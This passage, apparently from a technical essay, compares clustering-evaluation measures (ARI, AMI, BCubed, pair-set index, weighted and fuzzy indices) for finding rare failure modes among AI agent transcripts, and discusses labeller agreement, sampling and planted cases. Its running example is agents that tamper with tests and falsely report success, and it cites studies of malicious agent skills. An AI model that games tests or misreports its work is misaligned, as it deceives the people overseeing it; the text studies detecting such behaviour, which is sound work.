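An F1 of 0.054 makes the loss in Grouping 1 obvious, although its adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 0.942. Precision and recall also show the type of loss, which F1 alone doesn't. High recall with very low precision means the class was merged, while low values for both mean it was scattered.

Best-cluster F1 can also be too strict. If an algorithm put the tampering runs in two pure clusters of ten, the score would drop to 0.667, although an analyst would find every case. A useful additional measure is the number of the class's runs that lie in clusters where that class is the most common. This count would be 20 out of 20 for the two pure clusters and for Grouping 2, and zero for Groupings 1 and 3. It would also be 20 out of 20 if every transcript had its own cluster, so it should be reported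 with the number of clusters.

*DR-GEM enables self-supervised machine learning for single-cell embeddings and annotations*, a 2026 paper on identifying cell types, relabels every cell as rare or not rare and reports sensitivity (recall) and specificity. Specificity is the share of ordinary items that the method leaves out of the rare group, and it's nearly always high when the class is rare. Suppose a cluster contains all 20 tampering runs and 20 of the 980 ordinary ones. Specificity is 960/980 = 0.98. Precision is 0.50, which describes the analyst's work better because half of the cluster is wrong.

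### Averages that count each class equally

An evaluator with many classes may still want one number. The unweighted mean of the best-cluster F1 scores, also called a macro average, gives each class the same influence. For Grouping 1 it is

(0.986 + 1.000 + 0.054)/3 = 0.680.

When the classes are weighted by size, the same three values average 0.971.

BCubed can be averaged the same way, first within each class and then over the classes. *DR-GEM* uses a balanced V-measure that gives each true class the same total weight. This is equivalent to rescaling the rows of the contingency table to equal totals before computing the entropies.

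| Equally weighted score | Grouping 1 | Grouping 2 | Grouping 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean best-cluster F1 | 0.680 | 0.889 | 0.673 |
| BCubed F, averaged by class | 0.800 | 0.909 | 0.747 |
| Balanced V-measure | 0.734 | 0.905 | 0.539 |
| ARI2 | 0.968 | 0.859 | 0.750 |

The top three scores rank the groupings as an analyst looking for tampering would. Balanced V-measure also gives merging and scattering very different scores, while mean F1 gives them nearly the same score. However, these scores still count splitting the ordinary class as an error. If Grouping 2 had 11 clusters of ordinary completions instead of two, its balanced V-measure would fall slightly below Grouping 1's.

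*Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* includes ARI2 because rare cell types are often of more concern than common ones. ARI2 takes the unweighted mean of adjusted recall over classes and of adjusted precision over clusters, then combines the two means as the ARI does. It reveals the scattering in Grouping 3, which scores 0.953 on the ARI but 0.750 on ARI2. It does not reveal the merger in Grouping 1, whose score rises from 0.942 to 0.968. The merger lowers only the precision of cluster A, which now counts no more than cluster B, which is pure. Giving clusters equal weight does not help reveal a merged class, because that class has no cluster of its own.

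Weighting classes equally does reveal losses that affect many small classes. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) gives an example with 1,056 items, in four classes of 200 and 16 classes of 16. The grouping recovers the large classes perfectly but never puts two members of the same small class together. Pair recall is 0.98 and the ARI is 0.97, but the unweighted mean of the class recalls would be 4/20 = 0.20.

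A macro average also hides the loss of a single class among many. With K classes, one class's score can lower the mean by at most 1/K. Suppose there are 20 other classes of 49 transcripts each, and the algorithm merges the 20 tampering runs with one of them. Mean best-cluster F1 is still 0.966. An evaluator with dozens of labelled failure modes should therefore print the lowest class scores next to the mean.

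### Weights set by severity

Counting every class equally is also a judgement about importance, and usually a poor one. A failure that the agent openly reports matters less than one it covers up. The evaluator can give each class a weight w_i and compute

(sum of w_i × score of class *i*) / (sum of w_i).

With weights of 10 for tampering, 2 for reported failures and 1 for ordinary completions, the weighted best-cluster F1 is 0.271 for Grouping 1, 0.974 for Grouping 2 and 0.259 for Grouping 3. Grouping 2 now scores far higher than the others, but only because tampering has 10/13 of the weight. With weights this uneven, the score for tampering alone would be easier to interpret.

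Weights can also apply to pairs. Wu and Wu (2020), in *Accounting for cell type hierarchy in evaluating single cell RNA-seq clustering*, developed a weighted Rand index with two tables of weights. One gives the credit for putting a cell of type *i* in the same cluster as a cell of type *j*, and the other gives the credit for separating them. The index is the clustering's total credit over all pairs, divided by the total for the reference classes.

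The weights are designed to penalize an algorithm less when it confuses similar cell types. In a constructed example with 50 cells of four types, two clusterings make the same number of mistakes, but one confuses closely related types and the other confuses distant ones. Both have the same ARI, while the weighted index is 0.927 for the first and 0.883 for the second.

Copying these weights for transcripts would be risky. Wu and Wu built the hierarchy for one of their real data sets from the cells' average gene activity, so cells with similar measurements counted as close relatives. The equivalent for transcripts would use distances between summaries, so a tampering run whose summary reads like a success would count as a close relative of a real success. The index would then penalise confusing the two only lightly, although that is the error that matters most. Wu and Wu note that weights can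 instead reflect how much the user values separating certain types, which is what a safety evaluator needs.

Even severity weights don't fully fix pair counting. If every pair that includes a tampering run counts λ times as much as other pairs, Grouping 2 overtakes Grouping 1 when λ exceeds 8.75 and overtakes Grouping 3 when λ exceeds about 10.6. But Grouping 3 stays ahead of Grouping 1 for every λ, because it wrongly joins 2,520 fewer pairs and separates only 84 that belong together. To reverse that order, a pair of two tampering runs would need more than 30 times the weight of a pair that links tampering with something else, a ratio few people would choose without knowing the result they wanted.

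Wu and Wu say that users must choose weights independently of the methods they are evaluating, since someone could otherwise try many weightings until a favoured method scores best. They recommend registering the evaluation plan in advance and checking how much the results change under other weights.

### Adjusted mutual information

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the chance correction of the ARI to mutual information. With the average of the two entropies as the maximum, it is

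AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H(class) + H(cluster)) − E[I]),

where E[I] is the mean mutual information when transcripts are shuffled among clusters of fixed sizes. AMI is therefore V-measure with a zero for chance. Giving each transcript its own cluster now scores 0, even with 100 classes of ten, where V-measure was 0.80.

Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, advise using AMI when the reference classes are unbalanced and some are small, and the ARI when they are large and equal in size. Their argument starts from a family of scores that contains both measures:

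AMI_q = (Σ n_ij^q − E) / (½(Σ a_i^q + Σ b_j^q) − E),

where a_i and b_j are the class and cluster sizes and E is the expected value of Σ n_ij^q under the shuffle. Setting q = 2 gives the ARI, and AMI is the limit as q approaches 1. A smaller q favours groupings with some completely pure clusters.

Romano and colleagues give an example with three classes of 50 items each, grouped in two ways. The first grouping recovers one class perfectly but confuses the other two, with 44 items of each in the right cluster and six in the wrong one. The second makes small errors in every class, with 48, 46 and 46 items in the right clusters. ARI is higher for the second grouping (0.81 against 0.79), while AMI is higher for the first (0.77 against 0.74). They argue that small classes need to be identified precisely, so a measure that rewards pure clusters suits such classes.

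The worked example has the kind of reference that the advice describes, with classes of 700, 280 and 20. The next table shows what happens as q gets smaller.

| | Grouping 1 | Grouping 2 | Grouping 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| q = 2 (ARI) | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| q → 1 (AMI) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| q = 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

AMI improves on the ARI, since it penalises scattering more than merging and roughly halves Grouping 1's lead over Grouping 2. But it still ranks Grouping 1 first, even though Grouping 1 lost the tampering. Grouping 2's clusters carry more information about the classes than Grouping 1's (0.684 against 0.593), which gives it the larger numerator. They also have almost twice the entropy, because the ordinary completions occupy two clusters, and this increases the denominator enough to put Grouping 2 behind.

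Romano and colleagues also suggest q = 0.5 for unbalanced references, which brings the two groupings' scores closer without changing their order. At q = 0.25, Grouping 2 scores slightly higher, but its score would be about 0.74 if it had ten clusters of ordinary completions instead of two. A more direct solution is to use H(class) alone as the maximum in the AMI formula. This chance-corrected homogeneity is 0.866, 1.000 and 0.857 for the three groupings, and splitting the ordinary class further doesn't reduce it.

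The chance correction also leaves a small bias. *FastAMI* (2023) notes that AMI favours groupings with more clusters when all are compared with the same reference. In 5,000 simulations, Romano and colleagues compared a reference of 100 items in four classes with random groupings of two to ten clusters. Under a fair measure, each number of clusters would score highest equally often, but normalised mutual information clearly favoured ten. AMI reduced this bias, and dividing by the standard deviation of the chance scores, instead of by the distance to the maximum, almost removed it. Romano and colleagues expect the bias to matter less when there are many items for each cell of the contingency table, so it is more of a concern when clustering a few dozen models than 1,000 transcripts.

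### Counting classes found and missed

Set-matching measures compare whole classes with whole clusters. The centroid index, which Fränti recommends and helped to devise, counts the clusters that an algorithm got wrong. Its basic form matches each cluster's centre to the nearest reference centre. A generalised version, which needs no centres, matches each class to the cluster that shares the most items with it, then matches each cluster to a class in the same way. A cluster that no class is matched to is an orphan, as is a class that no cluster is matched to. The index is the number of orphan classes or the number of orphan clusters, whichever is larger, so 0 means that every class has a counterpart.

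The generalised index is 1 for all three groupings. In Groupings 1 and 3, no cluster maps to the tampering class, so it is an orphan. In Grouping 2, the orphan is one of the two clusters of ordinary completions. It is much more useful to count missed classes and redundant clusters separately. Groupings 1 and 3 each have one missed class and no redundant cluster, while Grouping 2 has one redundant cluster and no missed class. "One of three classes missed" is easier to understand than an ARI of 0.942, and the evaluator can add the name of the missed class.

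Fränti acknowledges that the index does not measure how well the algorithm found a class. If three tampering runs formed their own cluster and the other 17 stayed with the ordinary completions, the class would count as found.

The pair-set index, which Fränti also recommends, is more detailed. It matches each class with at most one cluster and gives the match a score of

n_ij / (the larger of the class size and the cluster size).

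The algorithm chooses the matches that make the sum of these scores, S, as large as possible. If K is the number of classes or clusters, whichever is larger, then

pair-set index = (S − E)/(K − E).

E is the sum expected by chance, estimated by pairing classes and clusters in order of size. In Grouping 1, the ordinary completions contribute 0.972, the reported failures 1 and the unmatched tampering class 0, so S = 1.972. With E = 0.98, the index is 0.491. Grouping 2 scores 0.552 and Grouping 3 scores 0.485.

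This is the right order, but the margin is small because Grouping 2 also loses a full match for its redundant cluster. With ten clusters of ordinary completions, the score for Grouping 2 would fall to 0.149. Without the chance correction, the mean match scores are 0.657, 0.625 and 0.653, and Grouping 2 comes last.

The best evidence for the pair-set index comes from data on real cells. *How does the structure of data impact cell–cell similarity?* (Watson, Mora and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 measures of the similarity between cells. In one of its data sets, two of the eight human cell lines made up about 40% and 50% of the cells, and the other six ranged from 0.08% to 3.14%. The researchers used each measure to build a network of similar cells, clustered the network and compared the clusters with the known cell types. They use two of the outputs to show how the scores differ.

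| | Six of eight types wrongly clustered | Six of eight types correctly identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARI | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| AMI | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Pair-set index | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The AMI shows a bigger difference than the ARI, as Romano and colleagues' advice suggests, but few readers would guess from an AMI of 0.91 that most of the cell types were wrong. Watson and colleagues chose the pair-set index as their main measure because errors in rare and abundant types affect it equally.

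Their procedure also avoided the index's main weakness, which is that redundant clusters lower the score. They adjusted the clustering algorithm automatically until it returned as many clusters as there were known cell types, up to a limit of 1,000 attempts. Most outputs would therefore have had few redundant clusters. Evaluators of transcripts, however, rarely know how many behaviours to expect, and they often want extra clusters so that small groups may separate.

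### Scores for individual transcripts

Gates, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy*, score each item separately. A transcript's score is the overlap between two probability distributions, one for picking a random member of its cluster and one for picking a random member of its reference class. For a tampering run in Grouping 1, the class gives probability 1/20 to each of the 20 tampering runs. The cluster gives 1/720 to each of its 720 members, which include those 20. The overlap is 20/720 = 0.028.

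When each transcript belongs to exactly one class and one cluster, its score is the overlap between the two divided by the size of the larger. This equals the lower of the transcript's BCubed precision and recall. The overall score, element-centric similarity, is the mean over all transcripts.

That mean has the usual problem, since Groupings 1 and 3 both score 0.961 and Grouping 2 scores 0.650. It is also not corrected for chance, and a single cluster containing everything scores 0.569. Gates and colleagues tested the measure on 1,024 items whose reference classes were all the same size, so their results provide little evidence about rare classes.

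The individual scores are more helpful. Gates and colleagues suggest ranking them, since a skewed distribution means the disagreement is concentrated in a small set of items. In Grouping 1, the 20 tampering runs score 0.028 and the other 980 transcripts score at least 0.97, so an evaluator who sorts by score will find the tampering runs at the bottom without having to decide in advance which class to check. In Grouping 2, the 700 ordinary completions have the lowest score, 0.5, and the tampering runs score 1.

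Gates and colleagues also average each item's score over many runs of an algorithm. They ran k-means 100 times on handwritten digits and compared the runs both with the true labels and with one another. Some digits, such as 3 and 8, moved between clusters from run to run. For others, such as 1 and 9, k-means regularly made the same errors. Comparing runs with one another needs no labels, but it can miss lost classes. If the algorithm put a failure mode in with ordinary completions every time, the runs would still agree on where to place it.

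### How much 20 cases can show

Scores for a rare class depend on few transcripts. Suppose an algorithm puts 16 of the 20 tampering runs in a cluster of their own and leaves four among the ordinary completions. Recall is 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.8 and n = 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%. A rival method that recovered 13 of the 20 would be well within that range. With 160 out of 200, the interval would be 74% to 85%.

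A margin of ±5 percentage points requires about 250 labelled cases. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample would need more than 12,000 transcripts to contain that many. If the 20 cases are the only ones in the collection, 16/20 is exact for that collection, and the interval matters only for predicting how the method would do on other runs. The interval also assumes that cases succeed or fail independently. Twenty runs in which the agent edited the same test file will probably end up in the same cluster, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated cases.

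Weighting classes equally makes small-sample errors more serious. For the *E. coli* proteins, two classes have only one pair each, and splitting both pairs lowers the unweighted mean of the class recalls to 0.66. Reuniting one of these pairs would raise the mean by 0.125.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. If a labeller mistakes two ordinary completions in cluster A of Grouping 2 for a new failure mode, the new class has a best-cluster F1 of 0.011, even though the algorithm correctly left them with the other ordinary completions. The mean F1 over the classes falls from 0.889 to 0.670, while the ARI changes only from 0.532 to 0.531.

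None of these measures can score a failure mode that nobody has labelled. If the labeller had accepted the agent's reports and marked the 20 tampering runs as ordinary completions, Grouping 1 would get a perfect score on every measure.

### A minimal report

An evaluator can cover most of these problems in half a page. The report should give an overall score, preferably the ARI, along with the number of clusters. It should print the contingency table, or at least the rows for the important classes if the full table is too large. Each important class then needs its own row of counts and intervals, as in this table for test tampering:

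| | Grouping 1 | Grouping 2 | Grouping 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.942 | 0.532 | 0.953 |
| Number of clusters | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Location of the 20 cases | 20 in A | 20 in D | 14 in A, 6 in B |
| Precision in best cluster | 20/720 (2–4%) | 20/20 (84–100%) | 6/286 (1–5%) |
| Recall in best cluster | 20/20 (84–100%) | 20/20 (84–100%) | 6/20 (15–52%) |
| Cases in clusters where tampering is most common | 0/20 (0–16%) | 20/20 (84–100%) | 0/20 (0–16%) |

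The evaluator should choose the important classes, and any severity weights, before running the comparison. When reading time is limited, another useful measure is how many transcripts an analyst must read to find the first case of the failure.

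## When the reference labels are uncertain, overlapping or missing

Errors in the reference labels become errors in any external score. In the worked example, each of the 1,000 transcripts had a single, correct label. In practice, the people and models that label agent failures disagree with one another, and they often label only a sample of the transcripts.

### How far labellers agree

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, measured how consistently people label failed agent runs. Two panels of three annotators read the same 182 runs, along with the task and the output of the tests. For each run they decided whether each of 18 failure modes applied. (The paper's main text gives 200 runs and two annotators instead.) The researchers compared the panels using Cohen's kappa:

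κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own rate of "yes" answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare failures. Suppose two labellers each find 20 cases of tampering among 1,000 transcripts, but only 12 cases are on both lists. They agree on 984 transcripts, or 98.4%. Chance would give 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.59. The ARI is kappa computed on pairs of transcripts, with "together" and "apart" as the two labels.

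Across all 18 failure modes, the panels had a kappa of 0.66. Six modes were below 0.5, including three that one panel never used, such as stopping too early. Kappa is 0 whenever one panel never uses a label, however often the other panel uses it. Shi and colleagues moved all six into an "Others" category. This category is reasonable for reporting failure rates but would make a poor reference class, because its members have nothing in common except that people disagreed about them.

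They then had a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the runs, and compared its answers with a combined human reference that accepted a label if anyone on either panel had chosen it. Kappa was 0.51, which may be optimistic because they had adjusted the definitions over 14 rounds using the same 182 runs. The model especially underused "unverified claim", the label for an agent declaring a task done without checking it. That label appeared about a tenth as often in the model's answers as in the human reference. An evaluator who used the model's labels to test a clustering method would have very few examples of a common failure.

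People can agree more closely if they work on the definitions together. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 50 runs of agents doing scientific research. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds, with the categories revised between rounds. A newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse.

A model that labels its own work can also inflate agreement scores. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to help find mismatches between what agent skills declare and what they do. Skills are third-party packages of code and instructions that give an agent new abilities. Two models from other companies then checked a sample of the capabilities Claude had found, and their kappa with each other was only 0.39. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the panel raised the share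 of claims that the judges upheld by 7.8 percentage points. Similarly, if one model both summarises transcripts for clustering and writes the reference labels, it could make the same mistakes in both tasks, and the score would count them as agreement.

### Labels that depend on missing information

Labellers can also agree and still miss a failure mode. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, studied how agents fail when researchers rewrite the agents' tool descriptions. A program used fixed rules to sort failed attempts into seven failure modes. To check its labels, the researchers gave 150 attempts to three language models, without the program's labels or the technical flags it had used.

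At least two of the three models chose the same label for 88% of the attempts. However, two of the seven failure modes never appeared among the models' labels. One was a broken transaction, in which the agent failed to open, fill in and commit a change in the right order. The other was getting stuck after the system rejected a call. The program had put 45 of the 150 attempts in these two modes. When the program had chosen one of the other five modes and the models had a majority label, that label matched the program's 77% of the time. The majority label therefore matched the program's in only about 67 to 81 of the 150 attempts.

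Liu and colleagues conclude that their labels are suitable for comparing overall patterns of error, but not for interpreting individual attempts. A reference for clustering needs labels that are correct for individual attempts. Their result also shows that missing information in the input can cause a low score. If the summaries leave out the flags that define a failure mode, no algorithm given only the summaries can be expected to recover it.

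### When wrong labels outnumber the rare class

A small error rate on a large class can add more false members to a small class than it has real ones. Suppose two panels label the worked example. Both find all 20 tampering runs, but each also mistakes 1.5% of the 700 ordinary completions for tampering, independently of the other. If a label from either panel is enough, as in the combined reference that Shi and colleagues used, about 21 ordinary completions join the 20 real runs in the tampering class. More than half of that class is then wrong, even though 97.9% of all the transcripts are labelled correctly.

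Requiring both panels to agree would remove nearly all of these errors, but it would also lose any real case that either panel missed. If each panel independently found 90% of the tampering runs, accepting either panel's label would keep 99% of them, while requiring both would keep 81%.

The 21 wrong labels would lower the ARI of a grouping that separated the three true classes perfectly to 0.941, almost exactly what Grouping 1 scored against correct labels (0.942). From the ARI alone, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the algorithm had missed the failure mode or the labellers had made a few mistakes. Recall for the tampering class would be 20/41, or 49%, even though the algorithm had found every real case.

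When a rare class gets a low score, it is worth rereading the transcripts labelled as that class before attributing the score to the algorithm. Rereading 41 transcripts takes little time. Finding real cases that the labellers missed is harder, because they could be anywhere among the other 959.

### Samples that contain no cases

Evaluators usually label only a sample. If a failure mode has prevalence *e*, a random sample of *m* transcripts from a large collection contains no case with probability

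(1 − e)^m.

If a failure mode has a prevalence of 0.2%, the chance that a sample of 500 transcripts contains no examples of it is 0.998^500, or about 37%. The scores would then provide no evidence about that failure mode. The chance of exactly one example is also about 37%, and one is not much better than none, because it forms no pairs with others of its class and its recall is always 100%. To have a 95% chance of at least one example, the evaluator would need to label about 1,500 transcripts.

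Stratified sampling is more efficient than random sampling if the failure is associated with something easy to detect. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts involve tampering. A simple search finds 500 transcripts in which the agent edited a test file, including 16 of the 20. If the evaluator labels 250 of these 500 and 250 of the other 9,500, the sample will contain about eight cases of tampering on average, compared with one in a random sample of the same size.

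Tampering makes up about 1.6% of the sample, eight times its share of the collection, so the ARI would drop more than it should if the algorithm missed the tampering runs. To correct this, the evaluator weights each transcript by the number of transcripts it represents, which is 2 for a flagged run and 38 for any other. The weighted estimate of prevalence is correct on average but unstable. The sample has a 90% chance of including none of the four unflagged tampering cases, which gives an estimate of around 16 cases in the collection. If it includes one, the estimate jumps to around 54.

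When computing weighted pair counts, the evaluator should count only pairs of different transcripts in the sample, and multiply the two transcripts' weights to get the approximate weight of each pair. If one unflagged tampering run is instead counted as 38 runs, all 38 copies fall in the same cluster and make the class look less scattered than it is.

Stratifying a sample by something unrelated to a rare failure does not help to capture more cases of it. Shi and colleagues stratified their 182 runs by benchmark, model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The human reference still contained only two cases of one failure mode, in which the agent changes a part of the program that can't affect the result.

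### Planted cases

Evaluators can also plant cases by adding transcripts with a known failure to the collection. They then know exactly how many planted cases there are and can count how many end up together. Tests on entirely synthetic data, which Tamkin and colleagues used for Clio, extend this idea. Planting lets evaluators estimate recall for the planted kind of failure, but not how common that failure is in real use.

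Planted cases may also be too easy. Wu and colleagues tested a detector of malicious skills on 360 attacks they generated by two published methods, and on 44 malicious skills that other people had released. The detector caught 96% of one generated set and 97% of the other, but only 64% of the real attacks. With only 44 real attacks, the 95% interval is wide (49% to 76%), but even its upper end is far below the results for generated attacks. The study tested detection, not clustering, and the real attacks may have differed in kind as well as origin. Planted transcripts are likely to make clustering easier too, because cases written from one template have similar wording.

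The number of planted cases can also change the clusters. With the minimum cluster size of 60 used in *OmicsBench*, HDBSCAN could never give 20 tampering runs their own cluster. If the evaluator plants 50 more, the total of 70 is enough for a cluster, and the test shows a success that would be impossible on the original data. It is better to plant a few cases at a time, keep the prevalence realistic and repeat the clustering with different planted cases.

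### Several failure modes in one transcript

An agent may repeat the same command for an hour, tamper with the tests, and then falsely claim that the original tests passed. The measures in the earlier sections require one class for each item, but labellers often find more. Fei and colleagues allow a run to have several of their 45 failure patterns, and Shi and colleagues let their model judge choose up to three failure modes.

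Liu and colleagues avoid overlapping labels by checking their rules in a fixed order and keeping the first that applies. Running out of turns comes first, so an attempt that broke a transaction and then ran out of turns counts only as running out of turns. A different order would give different class sizes. A safety evaluator who needs single labels could put the most serious failure first, but a cluster based on the less serious one would then count as partly wrong.

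Other measures keep all the labels. Amigó and colleagues extended BCubed, the item-by-item precision and recall, to count how many groups two items share. *On the evaluation potential of quality functions in community detection* (2015) gives the formulas. If two transcripts share *s* clusters and *t* reference classes, then

precision for the pair = min(s, t)/s,

recall for the pair = min(s, t)/t.

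A transcript's precision is the average over all transcripts that share a cluster with it, including itself, and its recall is the average over those that share a class with it. The overall scores average these values over all transcripts. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which uses this measure for groups of related words, notes that the measure gives the same result as standard BCubed when nothing overlaps.

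The Omega index, which Collins and Dent proposed in 1988, extends the ARI instead. Two transcripts count as an agreement only if they share exactly the same number of groups in both clusterings. The index is

ω = (A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is the share of pairs that agree and E is the share expected by chance. To get E, multiply the share of pairs with *k* classes in common by the share with *k* clusters in common, and add up the products for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is Cohen's kappa with more than two possible answers, and it equals the ARI when nothing overlaps.

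Fuzzy measures give each item a degree of membership in every group, and the degrees add up to 1. Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusted Concordance Index, an extension of the Adjusted Rand index*, build on a fuzzy Rand index by Hüllermeier and others. The similarity of two items is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their memberships. If a pair's similarity is E_ref in the reference and E_grp in the grouping, its concordance is

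1 − |E_ref − E_grp|.

The mean concordance over all pairs replaces the Rand index. To correct for chance, the researchers shuffle the pair similarities many times, take the average concordance as the expected value, and rescale the score as in the ARI. In their example with four items, the mean concordance is 0.637 and the expected value is 0.697, so the adjusted score is (0.637 − 0.697)/(1 − 0.697) = −0.20. For groupings without partial membership, the expected value is the same as in the usual ARI. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the two scores differed by less than a millionth on average.

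The three approaches can give different results for a single pair. Suppose transcripts *a* and *b* both involve tampering and a false claim of success, and an algorithm puts them in one cluster. In the fuzzy version, each transcript has a membership of 0.5 in each reference class. The last column shows what happens if *b* involves only tampering.

| | *a* and *b* both have two labels | *a* has two labels, *b* only tampering |
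|---|---:|---:|
| Classes in common | 2 | 1 |
| Clusters in common | 1 | 1 |
| Extended BCubed precision | 1 | 1 |
| Extended BCubed recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Agreement in the Omega index | 0 | 1 |
| Fuzzy concordance | 1 | 0.5 |

For the first pair, the Omega index gives no credit, as if the algorithm had separated the transcripts. Fuzzy concordance gives full credit because the two transcripts have identical memberships. For the second pair, fuzzy concordance drops to 0.5 because a second label reduces *a*'s membership in the tampering class. That reduction doesn't suit failures that occur together, because an agent that also lies about tampering has not tampered any less.

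Fuzzy memberships are a better way to record doubt. If two of three labellers think a run involves tampering and the third disagrees, its memberships could be 0.67 and 0.33. Amodio and colleagues object to converting such values into single labels, because very different memberships can produce the same labels. For example, a class whose runs were all labelled unanimously would look the same as one whose runs were all labelled by a two-to-one majority. They also warn that several other fuzzy versions of the Rand index give less than 1 when comparing a grouping with itself.

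For failures that occur together, extended BCubed is usually the better choice because it gives partial credit, but it can give a perfect score to clusters that don't match the reference. *MOCICE-BCubed F1* (2015) lists a condition that other researchers had proposed for overlapping clusters, that only a grouping identical to the reference should get the best score. Extended BCubed doesn't satisfy it. For example, three runs might have three failure modes, each occurring in a different pair of runs, and an algorithm might put all three runs in one cluster and also give each run a cluster of its own. Every pair then shares one class and one cluster, and every run belongs to two classes and two clusters, so precision and recall are both 1 even though no cluster matches a failure mode.

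Entropy-based measures also have versions for overlapping clusters. *Accuracy Evaluation of Overlapping and Multi-resolution Clustering Algorithms on Large Datasets* (2019) warns that values from one such version of normalised mutual information aren't comparable with those from the standard version. An evaluator interested in one particular failure, such as tampering, may not need any of these measures. The number of tampering runs in each cluster doesn't depend on the runs' other labels, so precision and recall for tampering are calculated as before.

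### Items the algorithm leaves unassigned

Some algorithms leave many items without a cluster. Wu and colleagues found 250,706 deviations in 49,943 skills and clustered short descriptions of them with HDBSCAN. The algorithm produced 137 clusters and left 86,624 deviations (34.6%) as noise.

Readers can easily overlook the third of the deviations that were not assigned to a cluster (the noise). The paper's headline figure, that 80.0% of skills have at least one deviation, excludes them. Including them raises the figure to 91.0%, though part of the increase comes from counting skills individually instead of by name. Model judges rated the clusters 4.77 out of 5 for coherence, and that rating also excludes the unclustered deviations.

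An external score needs a rule for unassigned items. Suppose HDBSCAN leaves the same share of the worked example unassigned, and puts 450 ordinary completions in one cluster and 204 reported failures in another. The 346 unassigned transcripts are 250 ordinary completions, 76 reported failures and all 20 tampering runs.

| | Dropped | Treated as one cluster | Each treated as its own cluster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
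| Transcripts scored | 654 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Purity | 1.000 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| ARI | 1.000 | 0.407 | 0.393 |
| BCubed F | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.611 |
| Tampering: precision in best cluster | none scored | 0.058 | 1.000 |
| Tampering: recall in best cluster | none scored | 1.000 | 0.050 |

Dropping the unassigned items gives a perfect score on every measure, because it also removes the tampering class from the reference. As with internal measures, an algorithm could raise its score by leaving out difficult items. Evaluators who drop items should report how many they dropped from each class.

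The other two rules give similar ARIs but have opposite effects on the tampering class. Putting the leftovers in one large cluster keeps all 20 tampering cases together, but they make up only 6% of that cluster. Giving each leftover its own cluster separates the 20 cases, and purity doesn't penalise this because every single-item cluster is pure. BCubed F falls under this second rule because most of the leftovers belong to two large classes, so separating them lowers recall. It rose in the earlier example with 60 leftover transcripts because most of those were one-off oddities that belonged alone.

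### References at different levels of detail

Two correct sets of labels can give the same clustering very different scores. For example, Grouping 2 would get a perfect score if its two clusters of ordinary completions separated new features from bug fixes and the labellers had made the same distinction.

| ARI | Grouping 1 (merged) | Grouping 2 (isolated) | Grouping 3 (scattered) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
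| Ordinary completions as one class | 0.942 | 0.532 | 0.953 |
| Features and bug fixes as two classes | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.496 |

Grouping 2 goes from last place to a perfect score, although the algorithm's output and the treatment of tampering are the same. The best-cluster F1 for tampering is the same under both references. An evaluator looking for a rare failure should prefer scores like this, which don't depend on how finely the reference divides the ordinary runs.

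How finely to divide the failures depends on the purpose. Shi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agents that wrongly declared success: those that passed the tests supplied with a task but failed the hidden ones, those that relied on a check of their own, and those that ran no real check. Someone counting wrong reports of success could put them all in one class, but someone trying to fix the agent would want to keep them apart.

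Finer labels are also harder to apply. Fei and colleagues measured a kappa between their automated judge and human experts of 0.75 for the 45 detailed patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes that contain them. Two people checked 150 deviations for Wu and colleagues. Both reached a verdict in 122 cases, and they disagreed in 12 of those. In all 12 they agreed on what the skill did and differed only over which capability it counted as. Broader labels would have removed some of these disagreements, but a label that is too broad can absorb a rare failure mode before the clustering starts.

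Labellers don't need a list of classes if they are asked whether two failures are the same, as *ProbeAgent* asks a model, but they still have to decide how similar the failures must be to count as the same. If there is time, they can give each failure the most specific label they can assign reliably, along with a broader category, so that the evaluator can compute scores at both levels. Detailed labels are easy to merge later, so this also avoids rereading the transcripts to split broad ones.

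## What published studies of behaviour clustering have measured

Six studies from 2024 to 2026 grouped conversations, agent actions or failures and published evidence about the quality of the groups. None of them uses the Rand index, the ARI, purity, V-measure or BCubed as its main evidence. Six studies are too few to show how common these scores are across the field, but they are likely to be rare because external measures need reference labels, and most of the tools in these studies are meant to find behaviours that nobody has labelled yet. The researchers measured other things, such as whether the clusters predict a new model's failures, or how soon a reviewer finds the first case of misbehaviour.

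### Accuracy on synthetic conversations

Tamkin and colleagues came closest to an external score when they validated Clio. They divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated synthetic conversations for each narrow category, 19,476 in total and in several languages. Given only the conversations, Clio formed narrow clusters and assigned them to the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

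This accuracy is similar to purity, except that a model chose the labels. No label can fit more of a cluster's items than the cluster's most common class does, so if each cluster received one label, Clio's purity against the broad categories would be at least 94%.

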